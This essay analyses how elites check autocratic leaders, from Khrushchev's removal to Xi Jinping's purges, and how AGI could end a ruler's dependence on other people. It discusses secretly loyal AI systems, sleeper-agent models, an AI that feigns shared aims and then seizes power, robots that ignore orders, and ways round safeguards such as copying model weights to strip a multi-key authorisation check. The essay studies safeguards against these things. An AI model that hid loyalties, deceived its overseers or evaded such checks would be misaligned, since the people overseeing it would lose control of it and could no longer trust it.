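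Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from the Soviet leadership without firing a shot, but an earlier attempt had failed. In June 1957 the party's top body, the Presidium, voted seven to four against him. Khrushchev insisted that only the Central Committee could dismiss him, and the defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, used military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, where they backed Khrushchev. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov, whose help had shown that he could also be a threat.

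By 1964 Khrushchev had alienated most of the people who had saved him. He had gambled with missiles in Cuba, presided over a bad harvest and split local party committees into industrial and agricultural branches, which threatened the careers of the officials who sat on the Central Committee. Leonid Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny spent months sounding out its members. The head of the KGB, the secret police, joined them, and the defence minister agreed to keep the army out of it. A former bodyguard of one of the plotters warned Khrushchev's son. Khrushchev asked a colleague to look into the warning and went on holiday to the Black Sea.

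On 12 October Brezhnev telephoned Khrushchev and asked him to come back for a meeting. The KGB had changed his guards. After his colleagues criticised him over two days, Khrushchev agreed to resign. The Central Committee accepted his resignation on 14 October, officially for reasons of age and health. He lived on a state pension until his death in 1971.

The plotters had nearly everything that makes a threat credible: the secret police, a neutral army, an agreed replacement and a body whose vote other officials would accept. They also had less to fear than Stalin's colleagues did, because Khrushchev had sent the losers of 1957 to minor posts, such as ambassador to Mongolia, instead of having them shot. In the coup example, if failure loses the plotters 5 instead of 20, the expected payoff of a plot with a 10 per cent chance of success rises from −8 to 5.5. William Taubman's biography, *Khrushchev*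 (2003), records that on the night of his fall Khrushchev told a friend that nobody could have suggested retirement to Stalin, and that the end of fear was his own contribution.

Khrushchev's removal was a slow check. He had sent the missiles to Cuba in 1962 with the Presidium's approval, and his colleagues held him to account for it only two years later. The threat of dismissal may make a leader more careful, but it can't reverse an order that takes effect within days. The victors also didn't restrain the next leader for long. They agreed that nobody should again be both party leader and premier, but Brezhnev still led the party until he died in 1982.

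### Collective leadership in China

After Mao's death, China's leaders tried to prevent another ruler like him. They made decisions as a group and developed customs about leaving office. A top leader served two five-year terms, senior officials retired at about 68, and the next leader joined the Politburo Standing Committee well before taking over, as Xi did in 2007.

The Party did remove leaders in this period, forcing out general secretaries Hu Yaobang in January 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in June 1989. But Deng and other veterans made both decisions, and Deng chaired the Central Military Commission. They could dismiss the holder of the highest party office because Deng had more authority and the army's support, but nobody held a comparable position over Deng.

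The customs lasted for a while without him. Hu Jintao gave up all three top posts on schedule in 2012 and 2013. His predecessor, Jiang Zemin, had kept the military chairmanship until 2004, so Hu's handover to Xi was the first complete one.

In March 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to remove the two-term limit on the presidency from the state constitution. The legal change was fairly small, because the limit had never applied to Xi's two more powerful posts, general secretary and military chairman, where only custom limited how long he could serve.

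Its political significance was larger, because a fixed term gives everyone the same date on which to notice that a leader has overstayed. That helps colleagues act together even if no court will enforce the limit. Xi publicly abolished that date five years in advance and nobody punished him, which showed each of his colleagues that the others would not resist either. At the 2022 party congress he took a third term as general secretary and ignored the custom on retirement ages. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted in Gazeta Prawna, said that Xi had broken every norm on promoting and appointing senior officials.

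### The fall of Zhang Youxia

If anyone in China could have checked Xi by force in 2025, it was probably General Zhang Youxia. He was a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, second only to Xi in command of the army, and one of the few senior officers with combat experience. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* notes that observers had long seen him as Xi's closest military ally.

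In January 2026 the authorities announced that they were investigating Zhang and General Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Both lost their seats on the state's military commission in late August. On 21 September the Politburo approved the findings against them and expelled them from the Party. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that the two men had formed cliques, been disloyal to the Party and taken huge bribes for helping others get promoted. Their cases went to military prosecutors, and the Central Committee confirmed the expulsions in October.

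Outsiders can't tell how much of this was corruption and how much was rivalry. The two often go together, since an officer who sells promotions gains followers. The commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* describes Zhang as the army's former chief anti-corruption investigator. In October he joined the Politburo, where he is the only soldier. An investigator knows many of other officers' secrets, but he is less likely than a field commander to have troops who would follow him against the leader.

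No officer visibly resisted. Zhang may never have had the power to resist, or Xi may have acted against him because he did have that power. If the second is true, a check existed until January, when Xi removed it. That would also fit the example of the four instalments, in which the ruler stops paying once his allies can no longer force him to.

Purges carry a risk for Xi, because a general who expects to go to prison whatever he does has little to lose by joining a plot. But that general would have trouble finding partners, since anyone he approached might report him to save themselves. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Infobae, point out that Xi has purged his own allies too, and that appointing replacements can't restore the lost trust.

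### The approach to the 2027 congress

Only 162 of the Central Committee's 205 full members attended the October 2026 meeting that confirmed the generals' expulsion. Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*, which draws on BBC reporting, puts total attendance at 279, including alternates, compared with 364 in July 2024. The Party has removed 51 Committee members so far in Xi's third term, compared with 35 in his first and 5 in his second. A member who wanted to organise a vote against Xi would have to approach colleagues who have seen these removals.

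The committee approved new rules on discipline. The official communiqué calls for better debate inside the Party and for limits on how the top official in any organisation uses his power. The same passage calls for stronger leadership by the Party's centre. The rules may well restrain provincial bosses and ministers, because Xi can enforce them, but nobody can enforce them against Xi.

The next party congress will meet in Beijing in the second half of 2027, when Xi will be 74, and most analysts expect him to take a fourth term. HeadTopics' *시진핑, 2027년 당대회서 4연임 유력…중국 권력 구조 변화* (2026) reports that the Party will choose 2,360 delegates by the end of June and reject any candidate it finds politically unfit, whatever his other qualifications. The leader's organisation thus chooses the delegates who formally elect the Central Committee, the body that could dismiss him.

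Xi has no obvious successor, and naming one would create a problem that political scientists call the crown-prince effect. Once everyone expects a particular man to rule next, ambitious officials start to ally themselves with him. The successor may then be able to push the leader out early, and he has a reason to do so if he thinks the leader is about to change his mind. Neil Thomas and colleagues at the Asia Society, quoted by Infobae, argue that waiting preserves Xi's authority now but makes it harder to prepare a successor. Xi also has reason to be cautious because he regards the choice of Mikhail Gorbachev as the Soviet Union's fatal mistake, according to Deccan Herald's *China Leadership*.

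Candidates for succession also have reasons to avoid being named. Victor Shih told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that nobody in the Party wants to be the designated heir. Mao's first three heirs died in terrible circumstances, and a fourth, Wang Hongwen, spent the rest of his life in prison.

Several officials born in the 1970s have recently become governors or ministers, and some observers have singled out Zhu Junmin, the new acting mayor of Shanghai. Fakti's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for* summarises an essay by the writer Deng Yuwen, who thinks a generally accepted heir is unlikely to emerge before the congress.

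A civilian vice-chairman on the Central Military Commission would be a sign that Xi Jinping had an heir. Xi himself was given that post in 2010, two years before he took over the Party. An heir who held it would have contacts in the army and a growing number of officials who expected to work for him, which would make him the strongest potential check on Xi in years. Xi knows this, so he may well leave the post unfilled.

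## What AGI would do to a leader's dependence on other people

Rulers have long needed other people to use force for them, and those people could refuse. Khrushchev lost office after the KGB replaced his guards, and Mubarak lost office after his generals declined to clear protesters from the streets of Cairo. AGI might let a leader use force without other people's cooperation, which would remove this check.

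Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* opens with an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei says that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are some orders most people will refuse. He argues that an autocrat with powerful AI would not face that limit.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how AGI could reduce a leader's dependence on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, which spreads some power through society. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such system exists, but if one did, a single person could use it to do work that now takes millions of people. The paper's main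 concern is someone seizing power in a democracy, but it extends the warning to autocracies. A ruler like Xi already has power, so he would mainly use such a system to stop his colleagues from taking it away.

### Three ways to need fewer people

The most direct way AGI could reduce a leader's dependence on other people is through singular loyalty, meaning that the AI openly obeys the leader himself. Forethought expects pressure in a democracy to make military AI follow the law, but thinks a head of state might still get AI that obeys him. He is often the formal commander, and fear of war could lead the military to deploy the AI before anyone had decided what it should do in a constitutional crisis.

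Xi would meet less resistance. China's constitution gives the chairman of the state's military commission overall responsibility for its work, so a rule that drones obey the chairman could pass as ordinary procedure. Generals and other Politburo members would have the most to lose. If machines guarded the capital and obeyed Xi personally, he could have his colleagues arrested without any officer's agreement.

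A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution but has a hidden commitment to one person or group. Xi might want such a system if his colleagues insisted that the AGI answer to the Central Committee. It could pass all their tests and still take his side in a crisis.

But a ruler who can give orders openly has more to fear from secret loyalties than to gain. Forethought thinks the head of an AI project is the person most likely to install them. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces his researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation builds the loyalty into the next, until the army is using machines that these systems designed. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though today's versions are crude and easy to detect. A later version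 might be very hard to detect if the only experts able to audit it worked for the project. Beria's control of the atomic project didn't protect him from arrest in 1953, but a project head with a secretly loyal army might be able to arrest the other leaders first.

Exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable systems, doesn't require robots. Suppose Xi's office had a model well ahead of anything the ministries could use. It could read the Central Committee's messages, estimate who would support whom, and recommend which general to transfer first. A Politburo member who wanted advice on resisting him would have to use a weaker public model, which might well refuse to help anyone organise.

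Developers would have good safety reasons to restrict a model that could design weapons or break into military networks, but Forethought worries that leaders would exempt themselves. If AI were speeding up AI research, a model a few months newer could be far more capable, which would increase those leaders' advantage. A ruler with exclusive access could also use the model to obtain the other two, for instance by asking it whether the army's machines were loyal enough for him to risk a purge.

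### Taxes and labour

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a plot. It argues that people keep economies and states working in their interests partly through deliberate choices about how to vote, when to strike and what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought, so they can't neglect people for too long without failing. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

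The argument is stronger for an authoritarian regime. Its citizens have no real vote, so their main protection is that the state needs their work. Forethought compares the effect of AI revenue to the "resource curse", in which governments that get their revenue from oil or minerals become less accountable to the public. The Gulf monarchies show how unaccountable a government can become with oil alone, though even they have to hire people to pump the oil and guard the palace.

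China's retreat from its COVID lockdowns shows that dependence on other people still constrains its leaders. Protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions. The protests were one reason, and the damage the lockdowns were doing to the economy was another. A government that depends on people going to work can't tolerate such damage indefinitely. If machines had been running the factories and ports, the government could have kept everyone at home for much longer.

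Soldiers who seize power also need other people's cooperation to govern. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. With AI to do the work of the people who wouldn't cooperate, the government might have stayed in power.

### How many people would have to defect

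A calculation with invented numbers shows how automation weakens this check. Suppose a regime needs 60 per cent of its coercive capacity, meaning its police, troops and guards, to survive. People supply a share *h* of that capacity, and machines that always obey supply the rest. If a fraction *d* of the people defect, the regime loses *h* × *d* of its capacity. It falls when that loss exceeds 0.4, so more than 0.4/*h* of the people have to defect.

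| Share of capacity that people supply (*h*) | Share of those people who must defect |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 40 per cent |
| 0.8 | More than 50 per cent |
| 0.6 | More than 67 per cent |
| 0.5 | More than 80 per cent |
| 0.4 or less | No defection is enough |

The regime can be safe without automating everything. When people supply only two-fifths of its strength, all of them could go home without bringing it down. Each step of automation also matters more than the one before. Cutting the human share from 1 to 0.8 raises the threshold by only 10 percentage points, but cutting it from 0.6 to 0.4 removes the threat to the regime. Officers who judged automation by its early steps would badly underestimate the danger of the later ones.

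The result depends on what defectors do. If each one joined the other side and cancelled out an equal amount of loyal force, the threshold would be 0.2/*h*, and people would keep some leverage until *h* fell to 0.2.

It also depends on the 60 per cent, which may be too high. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They seize the radio station, or they call the senior officers together, announce that everyone present has agreed, and see whether anybody objects. Davidson concludes that 10 per cent of the forces could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing.

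A ruler could use the same logic to stay in office. If he had even a small force of machines in the capital, he might only need his soldiers to stay in their barracks.

### What surveillance has changed so far

The best evidence on whether AI already strengthens an authoritarian regime comes from facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies signed with facial-recognition companies. They compared these with 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

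Finding out whether the AI worked was harder, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if AI caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which officials don't control. Some kinds of weather make protests more likely, particularly on days when people elsewhere in China are already protesting. In prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone had no effect.

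AI that schools, hospitals and public banks bought made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. But the main estimate is imprecise, and two of its four versions fall short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This is a small real-world example of *h* falling. The contracts also helped the companies, which had released about ten more software products, including commercial ones, two years after their first such contract. But Beraja and colleagues caution that China's stability does not yet rest mainly on AI.

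In research across countries, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, quoted in Democracy Digest, found that autocracies using digital repression faced a lower risk of protests than those that did not. The correlation may not be causal, because stable regimes may have more money for such tools.

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical. It points out that the number of protests recorded by the China Dissent Monitor has kept rising even as surveillance has grown. This is consistent with the weather study, because unpaid wages and seized land can push the number up while AI keeps it lower than it would otherwise have been.

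Carrozza and colleagues think AI does more for governments that are only now becoming authoritarian, because they can buy surveillance without first building a network of neighbourhood committees and local officials like China's. Some are buying it, and Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study that found 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance.

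China still relies on people for most of the work of surveillance and policing. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes the most automated parts of the system. The country has about 700 million surveillance cameras. The cities of Yichang and Wuyishan are the first to use a Lenovo system in which one AI agent directs others and can carry out decisions, though humans set the goals and approve important decisions. Police in Hangzhou have a humanoid robot, but police robots may only identify suspicious behaviour and guide people, not make arrests. Weber also cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who says millions of informers do more to suppress dissent than cameras or AI.

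Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) likewise argues that a regime can see everything and still depend for enforcement on henchmen who may shirk, disobey or change sides.

Better surveillance can weaken that check even if every henchman stays human. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), an economist expects autocracies to look less violent as technology helps them deter unrest. If no crowd gathers, no officer has to decide whether to fire on it, and the ruler may never give the order that would have split his army.

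None of these studies measures how AI affects plots inside a regime. Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, argues that AI reduces a ruler's problems with disloyal agents but is particularly effective against challenges from outside the regime. The evidence therefore covers only one of Svolik's two problems, controlling the population. The claim that AGI would end a ruler's dependence on his colleagues is still a prediction.

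### False alarms and hidden opinions

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes the most developed objection, which is about errors. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. If officials set it low, the system flags many innocent people and angers them, and if they set it high, the system misses real opponents.

Because real opponents are rare, even an accurate screening system can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police then have to investigate some 10,000 people or ignore the system's warnings.

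People also adapt to surveillance and censorship by changing their slang, leaving their phones at home or holding up blank sheets of paper, as protesters in China did in 2022. Officials misuse the tools too. That same year, local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' COVID health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

Repression also makes the data used to train AI less informative, because frightened people hide what they think. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). In an experiment with Chinese data, AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Accuracy fell most in crises, when people suddenly said what they believed, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

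Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, but this is true only if accuracy stays fixed. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the same system would flag about 100 innocent people, compared with 10,000 at 99 per cent. An AGI could also investigate each alarm itself, so the number of human investigators would no longer be a limit. If a second check were also 99 per cent accurate and made different mistakes from the first, it would cut 10,000 false alarms to 100. The regime would still have to choose a threshold, but a bad choice would do it far less harm.

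Hidden opinions are a better reason to think that a ruler with an excellent AGI might still face a sudden mass protest. The AGI can't detect a grievance that someone has never expressed, and an obedient population would give it little to learn from. If a protest broke out, the ruler would need people willing to stop it by force, or machines that could.

In Iran in January 2026, millions of people protested in spite of the regime's AI cameras. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the regime survived through extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people, and that it used foreign militias. They treat this as evidence of the limits of AI. It is also evidence of how much the regime needed men who were willing to shoot, a need that autonomous weapons would remove.

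The objection is weakest for the ruler's colleagues, because there are so few of them. Suppose 20 of the Central Committee's 205 full members would join a plot. A system with 99 per cent accuracy would probably identify all 20 and wrongly accuse about two others. There have been so many removals in Xi's current term that two mistaken ones would not stand out.

Reaching 99 per cent accuracy would be very hard with people who have spent their careers hiding their opinions, and there have been too few real plots to train a model on. But plotters have to talk to one another, and a record of whom Brezhnev and Podgorny met in 1964 might have alarmed even Khrushchev.

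### The people who run the machines

An automated security force would still need people to build, repair and update it, and they would pose the same guardianship dilemma as the soldiers it replaced. In the illustration, a regime that gets only 0.3 of its capacity from people would survive even if all its soldiers defected. But technicians who disabled more than four-sevenths of its machines (about 57 per cent) would bring it down even if every soldier stayed loyal. A handful of people might be able to disable that many if all the machines took software updates from one place.

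A ruler could divide the work among rival teams and have each inspect the others' machines. China already does something similar with its security services. According to Weber, Pei argues that the Party keeps several so that it never has to rely on one. Dividing an AGI project would be riskier, since each team would have a powerful system and perhaps a patron in the Politburo.

A more capable system would need fewer of these people. Forethought expects AI to take over most AI research, after which the only people guarding the software might be a project head and a few assistants. Chip factories, power stations and repair shops would probably need people for longer, because they depend on physical work. But existing machines would keep running during a strike at a chip factory, even though no new ones would arrive, so the strike could not stop Xi from arresting a minister that evening.

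The project head would then be in the position of a very able deputy. A cautious ruler prefers mediocre deputies, but a mediocre project head might fail to build an AGI, or fail to notice that someone else had tampered with it.

### A system that betrays its owner

A ruler who no longer needed people would depend entirely on the AI system. Forethought considers a person who tries to seize power using AI that only pretends to share their aims. That person might succeed at first and then lose power to the AI. Weber imagines a milder failure, in which police robots learn to ignore officers' instructions because the instructions make them less efficient.

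Only better methods of making AI reliable, and of checking that it is, would help answer this objection. Greater capability would not, because a more capable system would be more dangerous if it were disloyal, and probably better at hiding it.

A sensible ruler might therefore keep human forces as insurance, but in the illustration this would again let them bring him down by defecting. To survive the failure of all his machines, he needs people to supply at least 0.6 of his capacity, and then he falls if more than two-thirds of them defect. To survive the defection of all his people, he needs their share to be 0.4 or less. No division of the same total force protects him from both. He could pay for a larger force, with enough people and enough machines for either group to keep him in power on its own, but the two might fight each other in a crisis.

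A system that hid its faults, though, would give him no reason to pay for any insurance.

### How long elites would have to act

The ruler's colleagues might move against him before the system was finished, and this objection depends less than the others on the system's limits. Like the generals whose ruler promised to pay them in instalments, they have reason to act while they can still credibly threaten him. Even his strongest supporters should worry, since Forethought points out that a ruler could eventually replace his closest allies with AI.

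China's elite would still have time to act if automation began tomorrow. The armed forces have about two million active members, and the police robots can't make arrests, so *h* is close to 1. But the elite might still wait too long. Xi could present each step of automation as a response to the United States, and sometimes that would be true. Each official could hope to be among those he kept, or leave it to somebody else to object. Officials would also have to share their concerns in private, which is what the new systems would make most difficult.

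This could be worse if AGI can monitor people before robots can replace soldiers. An AGI that reads messages and gives political advice needs only data centres, while an army of robots needs factories and years of production. Xi could therefore be able to detect a plot while he still depended on soldiers, and use that period to remove the officers most likely to refuse his orders. His colleagues might be unable to organise safely even while they could still defeat him by force.

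Plotters might also have less time than in the past. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people would think and meet no faster than before. At that pace, a plot that took six months to organise would span about five years of progress at the old rate. Robots and weapons would advance more slowly than software, because building and testing them takes time.

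Xi's colleagues could protect themselves without deposing him by insisting that no one person command the automated forces. They would be best placed to do so while those forces were still a small part of the military budget and Xi still needed human officers to carry out an arrest.

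## Mechanisms that could limit a leader's use of the system

A rule against one-person command of the automated forces is one of many proposed safeguards. Forethought has the fullest list, which it wrote for democracies, though it thinks many of the principles apply elsewhere. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power.

In a country like China, the value of a safeguard depends on whether anyone would notice the leader breaking it, whether anyone could punish him before he got what he wanted, and why he would agree to it beforehand. Nobody can impose a safeguard on Xi against his will, so he would have to want it himself or need something from the people who wanted it.

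Xi might want some of these mechanisms. A rule that several officials must approve an order would also stop a project head or a general from turning the system on him, and it could protect his family and allies after his death. Forethought adds that many leaders seize more power only when an easy chance comes along. A safeguard might therefore restrain a leader who never set out to remove it, even if a determined leader could.

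### Five keys, three signatures

Under joint authorisation, a system carries out certain orders only if several officials approve them. Forethought recommends this for military AI. Orders could pass through several officers in the normal hierarchy, or require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them.

Suppose five of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, including Xi, hold keys to an AGI. The system will not help detain a member of the Central Committee or send armed robots into the capital unless three keyholders approve. Each key is a secret number stored on a small device, which its holder uses to sign orders electronically. Nobody can forge another member's signature, so in principle Xi needs two colleagues to approve such an order.

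Xi could defeat the rule most quietly by choosing who holds the keys. Suppose each keyholder he can't count on would refuse an improper order with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. Three refusals block the order.

| Keys Xi can count on, including his own | Chance that the others block the order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84 per cent |
| 1 | 65 per cent |
| 2 | 34 per cent |
| 3 | 0 |

With two dependable keys, for example, Xi fails only if all three other keyholders refuse, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. The first row applies only if Xi has no key himself, so denying him one would do as much good as preventing one loyal appointment. The numbers are invented and probably generous, because frightened colleagues would not decide independently, and each might sign once he expected the others to.

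All six of Xi's colleagues on the current committee joined it while he was leader. Of these, Ding Xuexiang used to run Xi's office and Cai Qi runs it now. If Cai and Ding held keys, Xi might have the three signatures he needed from the start.

If the keyholders were more independent than that, Xi could have human police arrest some of them. The effect would depend on what the rule said about an arrested member's key. If the key passed to an acting replacement chosen by Xi, two arrests would give him a majority. If it stopped working until the Central Committee elected a successor, two arrests would leave three working keys, and Xi would need all of them. A third arrest would lock the system.

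A key that lapses is the better design, but a plane crash or a foreign attack could leave the country unable to use its most important system. Xi could cite that danger to ask for an emergency exception, which would then be the easiest way around the rule.

The leader could also avoid the keys by having a loyal engineer copy the model and remove the signature check from the copy. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a few dozen high-end chips could run it. An AGI might be larger, but copying it would still be far quicker than training another. The other keyholders would go on approving and refusing orders on the official system, and its records would not show the copy.

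To prevent this, the check would have to be in the hardware. The model would stay encrypted except inside chips that run it only with valid signatures. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a related idea, chips that won't run AI agents without a certificate, and compare it to the hardware that lets Apple control which apps people install on an iPhone. Each keyholder would also need his own engineers in the data centre to look for copies, because anyone who stole the unencrypted model could run it on ordinary chips.

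The system could also notify all 205 full members of the Central Committee whenever someone asked to use it against a senior official. The members would then know about a breach, but someone would still have to punish it. The keyholders would need an armed force that would side with them, and fixed terms that Xi could not cut short. Xi might accept these limits early in the project, when he had as much reason as his colleagues to fear the project's head. He would have much less reason to keep them once the system worked and its engineers were loyal to him.

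### How the Soviet Union divided control of its warheads

Soviet leaders needed their army to be able to use nuclear weapons but did not want it to control them. One of their solutions was to divide custody. According to a source quoted in a CIA report (1963), the KGB guarded the warhead depots and escorted warheads, in special railway cars, to the units that would receive them. Neither a rebellious general nor a rebellious KGB chief would have had both missiles and warheads.

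This arrangement does well on all three questions. Guards could count warheads, so they would probably have noticed a theft. They were armed and already at the depot, so they could act at once. Soviet leaders accepted the arrangement because it protected them from their own officers. But it was not designed to restrain the leader, who had authority over both services.

Leaders could also change how control of nuclear weapons was divided. A CIA history of atomic intelligence records that purges after Beria's execution reduced the security service's presence in the nuclear complex. Today a special directorate of Russia's defence ministry stores and delivers the warheads.

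By 1991 the Soviet Union also had a joint-authorisation rule. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all had to approve the use of nuclear weapons, except in retaliation, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Bruce Blair, a nuclear command expert at the Brookings Institution, called Soviet safeguards "much more stringent" than those of any other nuclear power.

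Requiring three officials to approve a nuclear launch protects well against one rogue official but poorly against three who are plotting together. In August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and seized his secret instructions for ordering a launch. The plotters included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, so they had the president's launch materials, a second of the three approvals and the security service. The coup collapsed within three days for reasons unrelated to this rule, including soldiers' reluctance to attack the crowds in Moscow.

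China could divide control of an AGI in a similar way. The army might guard the data centre, the security ministry might hold the encryption keys, and a Party office might approve the users. Xi would probably welcome this, since he already benefits from several security services that watch one another.

The comparison with warheads fails partly because an AGI, unlike a warhead, could be copied onto a drive. It also fails because a government hopes never to use its warheads but would use an AGI thousands of times a day. Three services could not review every request, so they would have to approve whole categories, such as "counter-intelligence", which would easily cover an order to read a rival's messages.

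### Putting party rules or the law above the leader

A specification could require the system to follow written rules even when the leader orders otherwise. The Party's constitution already has some suitable text. It forbids personality cults and places individual members below the organisation, so Xi could hardly object to the principle in public.

Xi could change the Party's constitution, though. In 2022 the party congress amended it to oblige members to uphold his position as the Party's core, so even if a system put the Party's rules above Xi, those rules would include a duty to him.

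Law-following AI, which refuses illegal acts even when they would serve its principal, applies the same idea to the law. O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to use only AI agents of this kind. They argue that a built-in refusal matters more for machines than for people, because officials often obey the law out of fear of prison, lawsuits or disgrace.

Their example is an American prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the law would not treat it as a person, and the staff who withheld the medicine would have been deceived. At LawAI's workshop, few participants disputed that the threat of legal liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

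O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want to prevent illegal acts instead of relying on punishment afterwards. An agency would test whether an AI agent refuses illegal orders, and the government could not use the agent until it reached a minimum score. Government systems could also refuse to deal with other agents that had not passed.

If Xi ordered such a system to find and detain three Politburo members that night, and no body with jurisdiction had legal grounds for the arrests, the system would refuse. The proposal's main appeal is that the refusal comes before the harm, so nobody has to assemble a coalition to punish Xi within a few hours.

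But if a system refuses an order and then does nothing, others can still carry the order out. Davidson told Filan that a small loyal force can be enough if all the other forces do nothing. Similarly, one obedient private copy could do what the official system refuses to do.

### When the ruler writes the law

A ruler who controls legislation can change what a law-following system has to obey. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of the field by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), attributes the advantages of using law mainly to its public legitimacy. In a democracy under the rule of law, legislation ideally comes from open, publicly accountable processes. O'Keefe and colleagues' claim about the law's legitimacy also concerns a republic. A system has much less reason to treat laws passed by China's legislature as independent of the leader.

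Beijing can also legislate quickly, and a law-following system's duties would change as soon as a new law took effect. On 28 May 2020 the National People's Congress authorised a national security law for Hong Kong. Its standing committee passed the law on 30 June, and it took effect late that evening, when the public first saw the full text.

Such changes would be easier if systems consulted regularly updated databases of the law in each jurisdiction, as Kolt and colleagues suggest they could. This is sensible for tax rules, which change every year, but it would also let a ruler issue a decree allowing his office to detain officials, add it to the database and get the system's help without any retraining. The system would still pass a test of whether it followed the law, because the decree would be part of the law.

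Xi could achieve much the same thing through interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule. They would forbid it to count on bribing judges or hiding evidence, but that ban doesn't help where the Party supervises the courts. An honest agent would predict that a Chinese court would uphold an order from Xi. Many rules that bind a government are also never tested in court.

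They also worry that a single American judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once, and suggest assigning such disputes to judges chosen at random from around the country. Random selection works as a check by spreading power among people who disagree, so it would be weaker in China, where judges answer to the same Party.

Drafters could make the law harder for the leader to change by giving the system a short list of core prohibitions, such as a ban on detaining Central Committee members without the Committee's approval, and delaying any amendment by six months. If Xi changed the list, his colleagues would have that long to respond. The delay would protect quite well against a sudden seizure of power, but only weakly against a patient ruler. Permanent prohibitions would stop the patient ruler too, but they would also bind a later government that wanted to reform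 the system for good reasons.

The delay works only if Xi can't retrain the system, so it depends on the same hardware and guards as the five keys. Without them, his engineers can delete any instruction that tells the system to put a law above the leader.

Xi might welcome an AGI system that refused illegal orders from everyone except him. He has complained that officials ignore his directives, and such a system would help him discipline provincial leaders. It would also protect some ordinary people from local officials. That protection matters, but the system would place no new limits on Xi.

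### Shared access, rival developers and audits

Forethought wants to share strategic abilities widely, including with every political party and with foreign governments. China's eight legal minor parties accept the Communist Party's leadership, so sharing a model with them would change very little. Bodies inside the Party would need access instead. If the premier's office, the army and the Central Committee had the same model as Xi's office, they could ask it which of them he was likely to move against next.

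Those bodies would also need their own computers, since Xi's office could otherwise read their questions. They would struggle to notice if the office kept a better model for itself. They could compare the two models' answers to the same problems, but only if they knew the second model existed.

Xi has a strong reason to oppose this safeguard, because a model that can warn his colleagues of a purge can also help them plan his removal. He might accept a version in which his office recorded every question they asked, but the safeguard would then become a way to monitor them.

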